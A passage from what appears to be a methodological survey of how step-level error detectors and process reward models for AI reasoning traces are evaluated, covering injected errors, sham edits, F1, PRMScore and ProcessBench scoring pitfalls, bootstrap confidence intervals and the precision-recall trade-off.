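In the second row, 39% of the people who read traces with an omission reported an error, but 15.5% of readers also reported an error where there was none. If such groundless reports were equally common among people who read the edited traces, only about 28% of them noticed the omission itself. A yes-or-no answer about a whole trace can't show which readers these were. If a detector names the step, the evaluator can compare its flag on an altered step with its verdict on the same step in the clean control.

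### Injected errors that are not errors

Suppose that 8% of the injected errors turn out to be harmless, because the altered statement is still true or the edit changed nothing. A perfect detector will not flag them, and its measured recall will be 0.92. More generally, if e is the share of injected errors that are not really errors, a detector with true recall R and false-positive rate F will have

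measured recall = (1 − e)R + eF

The second term is there because the detector flags some of the mislabelled steps by mistake, and the evaluator counts those flags as hits. With e = 0.08:

| Detector | True recall | False-positive rate | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| Fairly good | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| Flags everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The fault lowers the perfect detector's recall by eight points but does not affect the recall of the flag-everything baseline, so an evaluator who looked only at recall would rank the baseline above the perfect detector.

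The 8% figure is the highest consistent with the volunteers' check of PRMBench. The volunteers judged cases rather than single steps, so 0.92 is only a rough estimate of the highest recall a perfect detector could reach on that benchmark. The corresponding figure for the edits by Park and colleagues is about 0.96.

### Visible traces of editing

An edit can also make an error easier to find than it should be. Two of the three everyday-knowledge traces that Kim and colleagues print as examples contain negated statements that begin with "Not true:", "False:" or "Incorrect:". In the logical proofs, some negated statements begin with a stray "not", as in "not Brimpuses are grimpuses". All of these statements are labelled false, so a program could find them by searching for those openings, without any reasoning.

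Not every detector exploits such marks. With ordinary prompting, two small Llama models labelled only 50% to 54% of steps correctly on the everyday questions, about what guessing would achieve. Veracity Search, the method Kim and colleagues propose, reached 84% and 90% with the same models.

Veracity Search needs the correct final answer. It starts with a guess about which steps are true and calculates the probability the language model assigns to those labels together with the correct answer. It then flips one label at a time, for 200 rounds. It keeps any flip that raises the probability, and occasionally keeps one that lowers it to avoid getting stuck on a poor guess. Models trained on the resulting labels to work without the answer did about as well on the logical proofs.

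On arithmetic, where the program changed numbers without adding such words, Veracity Search with the Llama models labelled only 61% and 65% of steps correctly. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap to the kind of error, since a false statement can be corrected by negating it but a wrong number has to be recalculated. That is plausible, but the added words may also have made the other errors easier to detect, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

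The size of the effect depends on how many edits are visible. Suppose a share v of the injected errors show signs of editing, and a detector catches all of those but only a share R of the others. Its measured recall is v + (1 − v)R. If R is 0.60 and v is 0.02, in line with the 2% of traces that lost their original style in *EST-PRM*, the measured recall is 0.61, a negligible difference. If v is 0.30, the measured recall rises to 0.72.

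Evaluators can test for this with a sham edit, which changes the wording of a correct step but not its meaning. If the detector flags sham edits more often than untouched steps, it is reacting to the editing.

In their main experiment, Shihab and colleagues applied the same idea to scores for whole traces. They padded traces with redundant restatements, reordered steps that didn't depend on one another, or added confident words such as "clearly". None of these changes should affect correctness, but padding raised the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by more than 10% in 47.6% of traces. Reordering reduced the correlation between Math-Shepherd's scores and correctness from 0.38 to about 0.23.

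Padding can do this when the score for a trace is the average of its step scores. Inserting n steps with an average score of s into a trace of k steps with an average of r changes the trace's score by n(s − r)/(k + n). For example, adding two restatements that score 0.95 to eight steps that average 0.60 raises the score to 0.67, although the reasoning is no better. An edit that lengthens a trace can therefore shift its score regardless of the error, which is a good reason to limit the change in length, as Roytburg and colleagues did.

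Sham edits also need checking. Three annotators examined 500 altered traces from *EST-PRM* and found 11.3% of the reordered ones invalid, compared with 3.6% of the padded ones and 1.1% of those with confident wording. Moving a step can break an argument that depends on the order of its steps, so changes in wording are safer controls.

### Natural errors left in the source

Injection begins with traces that are supposed to be correct, but the evidence for this is sometimes weak. For their arithmetic and everyday questions, Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the correct answer, had it write the steps, and assumed that every step was right. For most of their questions, Wu and colleagues accepted a model's reasoning if its final answer matched the known one. They had also deliberately kept questions that GPT-4o-mini got wrong at least half the time, and *ProcessBench* showed that correct answers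 are most often reached through wrong steps on hard questions. Checking the final answer would miss these errors, though the later expert review in *MedPRMBench* may have caught some of them.

If a detector finds one of these leftover errors, the evaluator counts a false alarm. Suppose that a test set has 1,000 steps. An evaluator has injected 100 errors, and 40 natural errors remain that nobody has labelled. The detector catches 80% of both kinds and flags 10% of the 860 correct steps:

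| | Injected errors | Unlabelled natural errors | Correct steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 100 | 40 | 860 | 1,000 |
| Flags | 80 | 32 | 86 | 198 |

Only the 80 flags on injected errors match a label, so the measured precision is 80/198 = 0.40. But 112 of the flags are on real errors, so the true precision is 112/198 = 0.57. The measured false-positive rate is 118/900 = 0.13, when the true rate is 0.10. Recall stays at 0.80, but only because the detector finds both kinds of error at the same rate.

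A perfect detector would flag all 140 errors and nothing else, so its measured precision would be 100/140 = 0.71. A detector that flagged only the injected errors would have a measured precision of 1.00, even though it missed every error the model made itself.

### Having people judge the flags

The remedy is to have people read the flagged steps and judge whether each is wrong. In the example, 80 flags already match verified errors, so 118 remain to be judged, far fewer than 1,000 steps. Reading a random sample of them may be enough. If people read 50 of the 118 and confirm that about 27% are errors, the evaluator can estimate that 32 of the 118 are real errors and that precision is 0.57, give or take about 0.06.

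Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, measured precision this way for a detector that reads published AI research papers. In their system, GPT-5 lists objective mistakes such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables, and a second pass removes doubtful ones. Human readers checked all 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. The readers belonged to the team that built the system. The 60 papers also came from those in which the system had flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake, a minority of the 2,500 it had checked, so the figure may not apply to papers in general.

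Checking whether a system's flags are correct can't measure recall, because it doesn't count the mistakes the system missed. To measure recall, Bianchi and colleagues injected mistakes into five papers that team members had helped to write. They made three copies of each paper and put six mistakes into every copy, 90 in all. Anyone could spot some of them, such as a miscalculation, but others required specialist knowledge. Over three runs, the system found an average of 60.0% of the injected mistakes. It did best on mathematical mistakes, at 66.7%, and worst on wrong cross-references, at 53.8%.

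The recall calculation left out any mistakes already in the papers. Precision measured on the same copies would have been far too low. The system flags an average of 4.66 mistakes in a published paper before any are injected, and it would find 3.6 of the six injected ones. If the five papers were typical, each copy would get about 8.3 flags, and only 3.6 of them would match a label, for a measured precision of 0.44. If people confirmed 83% of the other flags, as they did in the 60 papers, the true precision would be about 0.9.

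The published precision and recall were measured on different mistakes in different papers, so an F1 score combining them would not describe the system's performance on either set.

A fluent explanation from the detector can persuade human judges that a sound step is wrong. Evaluators can reduce this risk by hiding the explanation at first and mixing in some steps that the detector didn't flag. Judging the unflagged steps also gives a rough idea of how many natural errors the detector missed.

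Final answers can't replace this reading. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) compares detectors that examine each step with ones that judge a solution as a whole, using the final answer as ground truth. It counts correct solutions as positive and reports higher precision and lower recall for the detectors that examine steps. Those detectors therefore let fewer wrong answers through but reject more solutions whose answers are right. If wrong solutions are the positive class instead, each of those rejections counts as a false alarm when scored against final answers. Some will be correct detections of bad reasoning that reached the right answer, and an evaluator can find out how many only by having someone read the flagged steps.

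## Computing precision, recall and F1

The same labels and flags can give different values of F1, depending on what counts as one item, how the evaluator combines results across traces, and how they treat traces with no errors. Papers often call the result "F1" regardless of these choices.

The differences are easiest to see in counts. If TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, the formula for F1 becomes

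F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

In this example, two traces have ten steps each. Trace A has one wrong step, and the detector flags all ten. Trace B has five wrong steps, and the detector flags four of them and nothing else.

| | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Trace B | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Both, pooled | 5 | 9 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

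### Pooling steps or averaging traces

Pooling adds up the counts from both traces before dividing, and gives an F1 of 0.50. Averaging the F1 values of the two traces gives 0.54. An evaluator could also average the precisions (to 0.55) and the recalls (to 0.90), then take the harmonic mean of those averages, which gives 0.68.

Pooled precision is the chance that a flag picked at random is correct. Trace A has 10 of the 14 flags, so it largely determines that figure. Pooling suits someone who pays a reviewer to check every flag. Averaging the precision of each trace gives every trace the same weight, however many flags it has, which makes sense if each trace is one user's problem.

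The 0.68 is hard to justify because the detector didn't achieve that combination of precision and recall on either trace or on the two together. The recall comes largely from trace A, where the detector flagged everything, and the precision comes almost entirely from trace B. Any bias is also upward, because the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall is never lower than the average of the F1 values.

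### The unit and the location

These figures all use the step as the unit. If the evaluator instead divides each trace into two five-step sections, a section counts as wrong if it contains a wrong step and as flagged if it contains a flag. If the wrong steps in trace B are steps 6 to 10, the detector now has two true positives, one false positive and no misses, for an F1 of 0.80. With the whole trace as the unit, both traces are faulty and both have flags, so F1 is 1.00. With a larger unit, a false alarm is not counted if it falls in the same unit as a real error.

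A verdict on a whole trace can come from the detector's flags or from asking the detector directly. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, compared the two methods on summaries that may contain claims their source text doesn't support. Four models from 2024 either judged the whole summary or listed every unsupported claim, with any listed claim making the summary count as faulty. Listing the claims gave higher recall, lower precision and a higher F1 than judging the whole summary. Trace-level scores obtained in different ways are therefore not directly comparable.

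The evaluator must also decide how close a flag has to be to the labelled step to count as correct. The allowance of one step that Yeadon and colleagues tried can triple the F1 of a detector that ignores the content of the trace. For example, suppose a detector always flags steps 2, 5 and 8 in many nine-step traces, each with one wrong step at a random position. With exact matching, its recall is 1/3, its precision 1/9 and its F1 0.17. With an allowance of one step, every wrong step is either flagged or next to a flagged step, so recall rises to 1.00, precision to 1/3 and F1 to 0.50.

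If the evaluator allows near matches, each error should match at most one flag. Otherwise, a detector that flags steps 4, 5 and 6 when the only error is in step 5 gets three hits and perfect precision, even though it found one error and raised two false alarms.

### Traces with no errors or no flags

Recall is 0/0 on a trace with no wrong steps, and precision is 0/0 on a trace with no flags. Averaging per-trace scores runs into this problem, but pooling the counts over all traces usually avoids it, because the whole test set will contain both wrong steps and flags.

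Add two clean controls of ten steps each to the example. The detector flags nothing in trace C and one step in trace D. The F1 of trace D is 0, because it has a false positive and no true positives. The F1 of trace C is undefined, and the average over all the traces depends on what the evaluator does about it:

| Treatment of trace C | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Count it as 1 | 0.52 |
| Leave it out | 0.36 |
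| Count it as 0 | 0.27 |

If the detector flags nothing on a clean trace, counting the undefined F1 as 0 is wrong, since the detector did what it should have done, but software that returns 0 for any undefined ratio will do this without the evaluator noticing. Counting it as 1 is fairer but still crude, because one false alarm lowers the trace's F1 to 0 and further false alarms don't change it. It is simpler to pool the counts across traces, which gives an F1 of 0.48 here, and to report the false-positive rate on clean controls separately. In the example that rate is 1 in 20, or 0.05.

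### The ProcessBench score

*ProcessBench* gives each trace a single result. Let E be the share of faulty traces for which the detector names the first wrong step, and C the share of fully correct traces for which it reports no error. The score that Zheng and colleagues call F1 is

2EC / (E + C)

If a detector flags several steps, only the first flag counts. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) takes the first step where its model's score for the solution so far drops below 0.5. For two process reward models from Skywork, Zheng and colleagues used the threshold that gave the best score on the GSM8K subset. The larger model, Skywork-PRM-7B, scored 22.9 on the OlympiadBench subset, but would have scored 27.1 with a threshold chosen for that subset.

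Adding clean controls doesn't systematically change this score, because E and C each come from one kind of trace. But it would lower pooled precision, because each added trace can produce false alarms.

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two parts, and is 0 if either part is 0. A detector that never flags anything therefore scores 0, as does one that finds fault with every trace. Some real models came close to these extremes on GSM8K (all figures are percentages):

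| Model | E | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct, one answer per solution | 28.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, vote over eight answers | 44.4 | 6.2 | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, vote over eight answers | 7.7 | 100.0 | 14.3 |

Llama and Coder have similar scores but opposite faults. Llama accepted almost none of the correct solutions, while Coder accepted all of them but located few errors. Anyone choosing between them needs E and C as well as the score.

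A detector's score also depends on how many answers it gives. In the main results, the open models answered eight times and the most common answer counted, whereas GPT-4o answered once. QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 71.5 with eight answers, ahead of GPT-4o's 61.9, but only 49.1 with one answer produced by always taking the most likely next token. That method may suit a reasoning model badly, so 49.1 could be too low, but the main results still compare eight attempts with GPT-4o's one.

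These averages also give the four subsets equal weight, although GSM8K has only 400 of the 3,400 traces. Pooling all the traces lowers Skywork-PRM-7B's score from 42.1 to 36.8, because it does best on GSM8K. OpenAI's o1-mini, which is good on every subset, drops only from 87.9 to 86.9.

### PRMScore

PRMScore, the summary measure for PRMBench, works on steps. Song and colleagues define it as

PRMScore = w₁ × F1neg + w₂ × F1

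In PRMBench, plain F1 counts correct steps as positive. F1neg counts wrong steps as positive, so it is the step-level F1 from the example with traces A and B. PRMBench says only that the weights w₁ and w₂ are designed to separate the models as much as possible, but the published scores fit equal weights. For instance, GPT-4o has an F1neg of 46.7 and an F1 of 86.9, and its PRMScore of 66.8 is their mean.

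Because this is an ordinary mean, a detector can fail completely on one kind of step and still get a fair score. About 16% of the steps in PRMBench are wrong. At that base rate, detectors that pay no attention to the text would score as follows with equal weights:

| Detector | F1 on wrong steps | F1 on correct steps | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0.0 | 91.5 | 45.7 |
| Flags 16% of steps at random | 15.7 | 84.3 | 50.0 |
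| Flags half of the steps at random | 23.9 | 62.8 | 43.3 |
| Flags everything | 27.1 | 0.0 | 13.5 |

The random guesser in Song and colleagues' paper labels half of the wrong steps and half of the correct steps correctly, so its PRMScore should be about 43. They give it 50 and conclude that some models do worse than random guessing. Random flagging can score at most 50, and only when its flag rate equals the base rate of errors. Math-Shepherd-7B scores 47.0, which is below 50 but still better than guessing by coin flip.

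PRMScore can distinguish detectors that F1 on wrong steps can't. Math-Shepherd-7B and ReasonEval-7B have almost the same F1 on wrong steps, 29.2 and 29.3. But Math-Shepherd flags 61.1% of the wrong steps and 48.5% of the correct ones, while ReasonEval flags only 21.2% of the wrong steps and 4.5% of the correct ones. ReasonEval's PRMScore is 60.1, 13 points higher than Math-Shepherd's, because most steps are correct and ReasonEval rarely flags those. Someone who needs to catch as many errors as possible might still prefer Math-Shepherd.

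The published results include recall on wrong steps, under the name "negative accuracy", but not precision. It can be recovered by rearranging the formula for F1:

P = F1 × R / (2R − F1)

This gives a precision of about 0.19 for Math-Shepherd and 0.47 for ReasonEval.

The multi-solution category needs separate treatment because it contains no wrong steps. If F1 on wrong steps counted as 0 there, no detector could score above 50, yet several score 100, so the score presumably reflects only the correct steps. A detector can therefore do well in this category by flagging few or no steps. MetaMath-13B, used as a critic, flagged only 6.3% of the wrong steps in the whole benchmark but scored 99.5 in this category. That score lifts its average for the "sensitivity" group to 65.5, although it scored below 50 in the group's other two categories.

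### Flagging everything under each measure

The measures differ most sharply on a detector that flags every step. Its recall is 1 and its precision equals the base rate π, so its step-level F1 is 2π / (1 + π). Suppose a test set has 100 faulty traces in which half of the steps are wrong, and the evaluator then adds 100 clean controls of the same length:

| Measure | Faulty traces only | With clean controls |
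|---|---|---|
| Step-level F1 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| PRMScore, equal weights | 33 | 20 |
| ProcessBench score | undefined | 0 |

The ProcessBench score is 0 because the detector fails every correct trace. It may still get faulty traces right when the first step is wrong, but that can't raise the score.

An F1 of 0.67 would look respectable in a results table, and existing test sets come fairly close to these conditions. Song and colleagues also built a physics set whose traces average 2.74 wrong steps out of 7.32. Flagging every step in that set gives an F1 of 0.54, twice the value on PRMBench.

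### Matching written descriptions to labels

Critics often describe an error in words instead of giving a step number. The evaluator then has to match these descriptions to the labelled errors. The evaluator could compare highlighted text instead, but annotators can reasonably highlight the same error differently. In one example from Peisakhovsky and colleagues, a summary mentions a "record number of sales" when the source doesn't mention a record. An annotator could mark the whole phrase, "record number", or just "record".

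Peisakhovsky and colleagues use GPT-4o as a judge. It receives the summary, the labelled errors and the detector's descriptions of the errors it found, and assigns each description to one labelled error or to none. A description matches a labelled error only if both refer to the same unsupported information, though their wording and reasoning may differ.

One example is a summary about squatters at a gold mine in the north of Peru. The labels mark the country, the gold and the north as unsupported details. The detector's three descriptions cover the north, the gold and a fact that the summary leaves out. The judge matches the first two but not the third, since an omission doesn't make a summary unsupported. Two of the detector's three descriptions are correct, so precision is 0.67. The detector found two of the three labelled errors, so recall is also 0.67.

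Peisakhovsky and colleagues count true positives as the number of labelled errors that have a match, not the number of matching descriptions, so a detector can't raise its precision by restating the errors it is surest of. If the detector mentions the north twice, it still has two true positives, but among four descriptions, so precision falls to 0.50 and recall stays the same.

To check the judge, people did the same matching on outputs from four models for 140 summaries. About 5% of the judge's matches were ones that people hadn't made (a precision of 0.95), and it missed about 8% of theirs (a recall of 0.92). These mistakes partly cancel, so the judge finds about 0.92/0.95 = 0.97 times as many matches as people do, and a detector with a true precision of 0.67 would be measured at about 0.65.

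The comparison between detectors may still be unfair despite the small overall error. GPT-4o did the matching and was also one of the four models under test, and figures averaged over all four can't show whether it matched its own descriptions more generously than the other models' descriptions.

The rule that a critic's explanation doesn't matter may be too lenient for reasoning traces. Suppose a critic objects to 48 + 12 = 66 because the trays should have been counted differently. It has picked the right step, but its explanation would mislead anyone trying to fix that step. An evaluator who cares about explanations can repeat the matching with the correct reason required, and report both results.

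### Confidence intervals

These scores come from a sample of traces, so they need confidence intervals. The standard formula for a proportion assumes independent observations, but steps from the same trace aren't independent. Later steps build on earlier ones, and a detector that misunderstands the problem may misjudge many steps in the trace.

In one PRMBench trace, eight of the sixteen steps are wrong because the solution uses the formula for a sum of sines where the problem needs a product. GPT-4o flagged all eight, while Math-Shepherd-7B missed seven. Since the eight errors share a cause, these results are closer to one observation about each detector than to eight.

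The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, can take this into account if the evaluator resamples whole traces:

1. Record TP, FP and FN for each of the n traces.
2. Draw n traces at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Add up the counts for the drawn traces and calculate precision, recall and F1.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the F1 values is the confidence interval.

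With only traces A and B, there are four equally likely draws. Drawing A twice gives an F1 of 0.18, drawing B twice gives 0.89, and each of the two mixed draws gives 0.50. Two traces provide almost no information about how good the detector is, even though they contain twenty steps.

If the test set had 50 traces like A and 50 like B, F1 would still be 0.50, and resampling whole traces would give an interval of about 0.43 to 0.57. Resampling the 1,000 steps individually would give about 0.46 to 0.54, which is too narrow by almost half.

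Traces can also depend on one another. An edited copy and its clean control share a problem and most of their text, so the evaluator should draw them together. The same applies when a benchmark contains several edits of one solution, as PRMBench probably does. To compare two detectors, the evaluator should score both on each drawn set of traces and calculate the difference in F1, since a hard trace tends to lower both scores.

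Equal scores can mislead when they are reported without confidence intervals. On PRMBench, o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Thinking both have a PRMScore of 68.8, but Song and colleagues ran o1-mini on only 394 of the 6,216 cases to save money. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so o1-mini's interval should be about four times as wide as Gemini's.

Resampling traces measures only the uncertainty from the choice of traces. For example, the human score of 83.8 on PRMBench comes from three volunteers, who each handled three of the nine categories, with 50 cases per category. Resampling those cases would not show how much the score might have differed with other volunteers.

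## Why precision falls as recall rises

Most detectors can be set to flag more or fewer steps. Flagging more steps raises recall or leaves it unchanged, and usually lowers precision. Researchers on document search noticed this in the early 1960s, when they compared the share of relevant documents that a search found (recall) with the share of its results that were relevant (precision). In *On the Inverse Relationship of Recall and Precision* (1972), Cleverdon called the first experimental evidence slight and agreed that critics had been right to attack the simplest version of the claim. The weaker version that survived is that, within one system, precision tends to fall as recall rises when results are averaged over many searches.

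### The precision formula

Suppose a test set has N steps and a share π of them are wrong. The detector flags a share R of the wrong steps, which gives πRN correct flags. It also flags a share F of the correct steps, which gives (1−π)FN false alarms. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, and N cancels:

P = πR / (πR + (1−π)F)

*Evaluation*, a chapter of van Rijsbergen's textbook *Information Retrieval*, gives the same formula for document search but calls the base rate "generality" and the false-positive rate "fallout".

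Dividing the correct flags by the false alarms gives a version that is easier to reason with:

P / (1−P) = π / (1−π) × R / F

The left side is the number of correct flags per false alarm. Within one test set, π is fixed, so precision depends only on the ratio of R to F, though π may well change once the detector is in use. Precision falls whenever F grows by a larger factor than R. A detector that already catches half of the wrong steps can at most double its recall, but if it flags only 7% of the correct steps, its false-positive rate can still grow fourteenfold.

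### Lowering the threshold

Suppose a hypothetical detector gives a suspicion score to each of 1,000 steps, of which 150 are wrong. The scores of the correct steps follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of the wrong steps have the same spread but a mean of 1.5. This detector is fairly good, since it scores a random wrong step higher than a random correct step 86% of the time.

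| Threshold | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 75 | 57 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 0.75 | 116 | 193 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 140 | 425 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| None (flag everything) | 150 | 850 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

Lowering the threshold keeps all the old flags and adds the next most suspicious steps, a larger share of which are correct. Lowering it from 1.5 to 0.75 adds 177 steps, of which 23% are wrong. Of the next 256 steps added, 9% are wrong, and of the last 435, only 2% are. Each additional error caught comes with about 3 false alarms in the first group, 10 in the second and 42 in the last.

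The new precision is a weighted average of the old precision and the share of wrong steps among the new flags. Of the first 177 steps added, 23% are wrong, compared with the 15% expected from random picks. But 57% of the steps already flagged are wrong, so adding the new ones lowers precision.

The two bell curves come from a model that Swets proposed for document search in 1963. He wanted to measure how well a system separates wanted from unwanted items, regardless of how readily it returns them. In the simplest case, his measure is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. Here that distance is 1.5 in every row of the table, although precision, recall and F1 all change. *Evaluation* lists several doubts about the model, including the lack of evidence that real scores follow normal distributions. The averaging argument holds without normal distributions, although the exact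 figures in the table depend on them.

### A measured case

*GENAUDIT* (Krishna, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) measured the trade-off with a tool that checks AI-written summaries against their source documents. The tool is old by now, but few studies show so clearly how precision falls as recall rises. The tool rewrites each sentence to remove unsupported claims, and every word it removes or replaces counts as flagged. Eight language models summarised news articles, conversations between doctors and patients, and Reddit posts. Annotators then judged the tool's edits and marked the errors it had missed. They found that 3.97% of the words were wrong. The tool had flagged about 40% of those words, with a precision of 95%.

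To catch more errors, Krishna and colleagues set a minimum probability for each word in the rewrite. When the tool's most likely word fell below the minimum, the program used the next most likely word and the model continued from there. This produced more edits. Raising the minimum increased recall to about 60% but reduced precision to about 40%, and F1 fell from 0.57 to 0.48.

In 10,000 words, the looser setting would add about 430 flags, of which about 80 (18%) would be on wrong words. That is much better than chance, since only about 2% of the words not yet flagged were wrong. By the formula the paper derives for random flagging, adding flags at random to reach the same recall would have cut precision to 7%. Precision still fell steeply, because 18% is far below the 95% precision of the stricter setting.

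Part of the fall in precision may come from the labels. The annotators had judged the tool's original edits but never saw the additional ones it made at the looser setting, so any error they had overlooked counted as a false alarm when the tool found it.

### Flagging everything

Once the threshold is below the lowest score, every detector flags everything. R and F are then both 1, and the formula reduces to the flag-everything baseline, P = π and F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

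In *The Relationship between Recall and Precision*, Buckland and Gey (1994) use this endpoint to explain why the trade-off is so common. In their example, 100 of 1,000 documents are relevant. A perfect search returns those 100 first, so its precision stays at 1.00 until recall reaches 1.00, then falls towards 0.10 as the search returns irrelevant documents. A random search's precision stays at about 0.10. Any search that starts out better than random has a precision above 0.10, which must fall to 0.10 by the time the search has returned every document.

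They also work through a smoother case, in which recall is 1.9t − 0.9t² after the search has returned a share t of the documents. Precision is recall times the base rate (0.1 here) divided by t, which gives 0.1 × (1.9 − 0.9t). It falls in a straight line from 0.19 to 0.10 as t rises from 0 to 1.

### Thresholds tuned for F1

Evaluators often choose the threshold that gives the highest F1. The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, is the number of flags plus the number of wrong steps, so

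F1 = 2TP / (flags + wrong steps)

F1 is twice the number of correctly flagged steps, divided by the sum of the number of flagged steps and the number of wrong steps. If the detector flags one more step, which has a probability s of being wrong, the denominator grows by 1 and the numerator grows by 2s on average. F1 rises if 2s is greater than the current F1 and falls if it is smaller. At the best threshold, s is half of F1.

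Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove this result for detectors whose scores are accurate probabilities, so that, for example, 30% of the steps scored 0.3 are wrong. For other detectors, the best threshold is the score at which the ratio of wrong to correct steps equals TP / (TP + FP + FN).

In the example with 1,000 steps, the best F1 is 0.54, at a score threshold of about 1.25, where the detector flags 179 steps and 90 of them are wrong. A step at that threshold has a 27% chance of being wrong, so tuning for F1 means flagging some steps that are almost three times as likely to be correct as wrong. The probability of error at the best threshold is always half the best F1, so it is never above 0.5, because F1 can't exceed 1.

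A weaker detector has a lower best F1, and so a lower threshold. The next table keeps the same 1,000 steps and changes only the distance between the two means:

| Distance between means | Flags at best F1 | Precision | Recall | Best F1 | Probability at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 149 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| 1.5 | 179 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 236 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
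| 0.5 | 403 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

In the last row the scores are uninformative, so every step has the same 15% chance of being wrong. That is above 0.13, half of the best F1, so the detector flags every step. Lipton and colleagues prove that this happens at any base rate π. If a detector flags c steps at random and a steps are wrong, its expected F1 is 2πc / (a + c), which rises with c. In the example, 150 random flags give an F1 of 0.15, 500 give 0.23 and 1,000 give 0.26.

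They show the same effect when a program tags biomedical articles with subject terms from a list of 26,853. The program assigns a rare term frequently if it loses the features that predict that term and its threshold is set to maximise average F1. A detector that flags most steps may likewise have scores that predict errors poorly and a threshold tuned for F1.

The threshold also depends on the other steps in the test set. In one of the paper's examples, an item with a probability of 0.1 should be flagged if no other item has a higher probability. But if the rest of a large batch have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is close to 2/3, so the threshold is close to 1/3 and the same item should not be flagged. A threshold based on how much harm misses and false alarms do wouldn't change with the other steps.

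### When precision rises with recall

Precision rises when the newly flagged steps are wrong more often than those already flagged. Buckland and Gey state the equivalent condition for document search. They call the trade-off unavoidable for any search consistently better than random, but the trade-off also requires performance to be best at the start and then decline. Suppose that 8 of a detector's first 20 flags are on wrong steps, and 14 of the next 20. If 15% of all steps are wrong, both groups are far better than chance, yet precision rises from 0.40 to 0.55.

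Precision can rise with recall by chance when there are few flags. If the first flag is a false alarm and the second is right, precision goes from 0 to 0.50. Buckland and Gey report a real search of a test collection in which precision recovers for a while as recall increases, then falls again.

It can also happen systematically, if a detector gives its most extreme scores to correct steps, as it might when they use unusual but valid notation. If the scores of correct steps in the worked example had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, a threshold of 2.5 would give a recall of 0.16 and a precision of 0.21. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 would raise them to 0.50 and 0.28. If the scores are accurate probabilities, this can happen only by chance, because each newly flagged step is less likely to be wrong than the ones before it.

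An evaluator can check for this by sorting the steps by score, dividing them into bands and calculating the share of wrong steps in each. If that share is lower in the top band than in the second, the scores need correcting before anyone chooses a threshold.

### Improving both with a better detector

The trade-off applies to one detector at different thresholds. A better detector can have both higher precision and higher recall. If the means in the example are 2.5 standard deviations apart, a threshold of 1.75 gives a precision and recall of 0.77, whereas the original detector had a precision of 0.57 and a recall of 0.50 at its strictest setting in the table. Raising the better detector's recall to 0.93 still lowers its precision to 0.51.

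A ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. In *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, Davis and Goadrich (2006) prove that, on a fixed test set, one detector's ROC curve is never below another's if and only if its precision-recall curve is never below the other's. At equal recall, two detectors have the same number of true positives, so the one with fewer false alarms has a lower false-positive rate and higher precision.

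If the curves cross, neither detector is better at every threshold, and a single summary number can favour the wrong one. In an example from Davis and Goadrich with 20 positive and 2,000 negative cases, the first detector has a smaller area under its ROC curve than the second (0.813 against 0.875) but a much larger area under its precision-recall curve (0.514 against 0.038). The first detector ranks over half of the positives near the top, so it is more useful to someone who can check only a few flags.

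Drawing a straight line between two measured points on a precision-recall curve is also a mistake. In another of their examples, also with 20 positives, one threshold gives 5 true and 5 false positives (recall 0.25, precision 0.50), and a lower one gives 10 true and 30 false positives (recall 0.50, precision 0.25). A straight line puts precision at 0.40 when recall is 0.35. But each additional true positive brings five more false positives, so 7 true positives come with 15 false ones, and precision is 0.32.

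Checking twice also improves both precision and recall. Buckland and Gey suggest a broad first search, followed by a different search within its results, since repeating the same search would achieve nothing. In the worked example, the detector flags 140 wrong steps and 425 correct ones at a threshold of 0. Suppose those 565 steps are rechecked at the same threshold by a second detector that is equally good but makes unrelated mistakes. It keeps 131 of the wrong steps and about 213 of the correct ones, for a recall of 0.87 and a precision of 0.38. The first detector alone had a recall of only 0.77 at that precision. The gain would be smaller for two critics built on similar language models, because they will probably share many mistakes.

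### Critics without scores

A critic that answers in words has no numeric threshold, but it can still vary in how readily it reports errors. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this "strictness" and study several ways to change it in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*.

They report the two parts of the ProcessBench score, E (accuracy on faulty solutions) and C (accuracy on fully correct ones). They treat correct solutions as the positive class, so they call C the true positive rate and E the true negative rate.

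The simplest way to change strictness is through the prompt. For ProcessBench, the stricter prompt told the critic to be "as critical as possible" and to recalculate. For *Hard2Verify*, it told the critic to act as a strict grader and gave more detailed rules. All figures are percentages:

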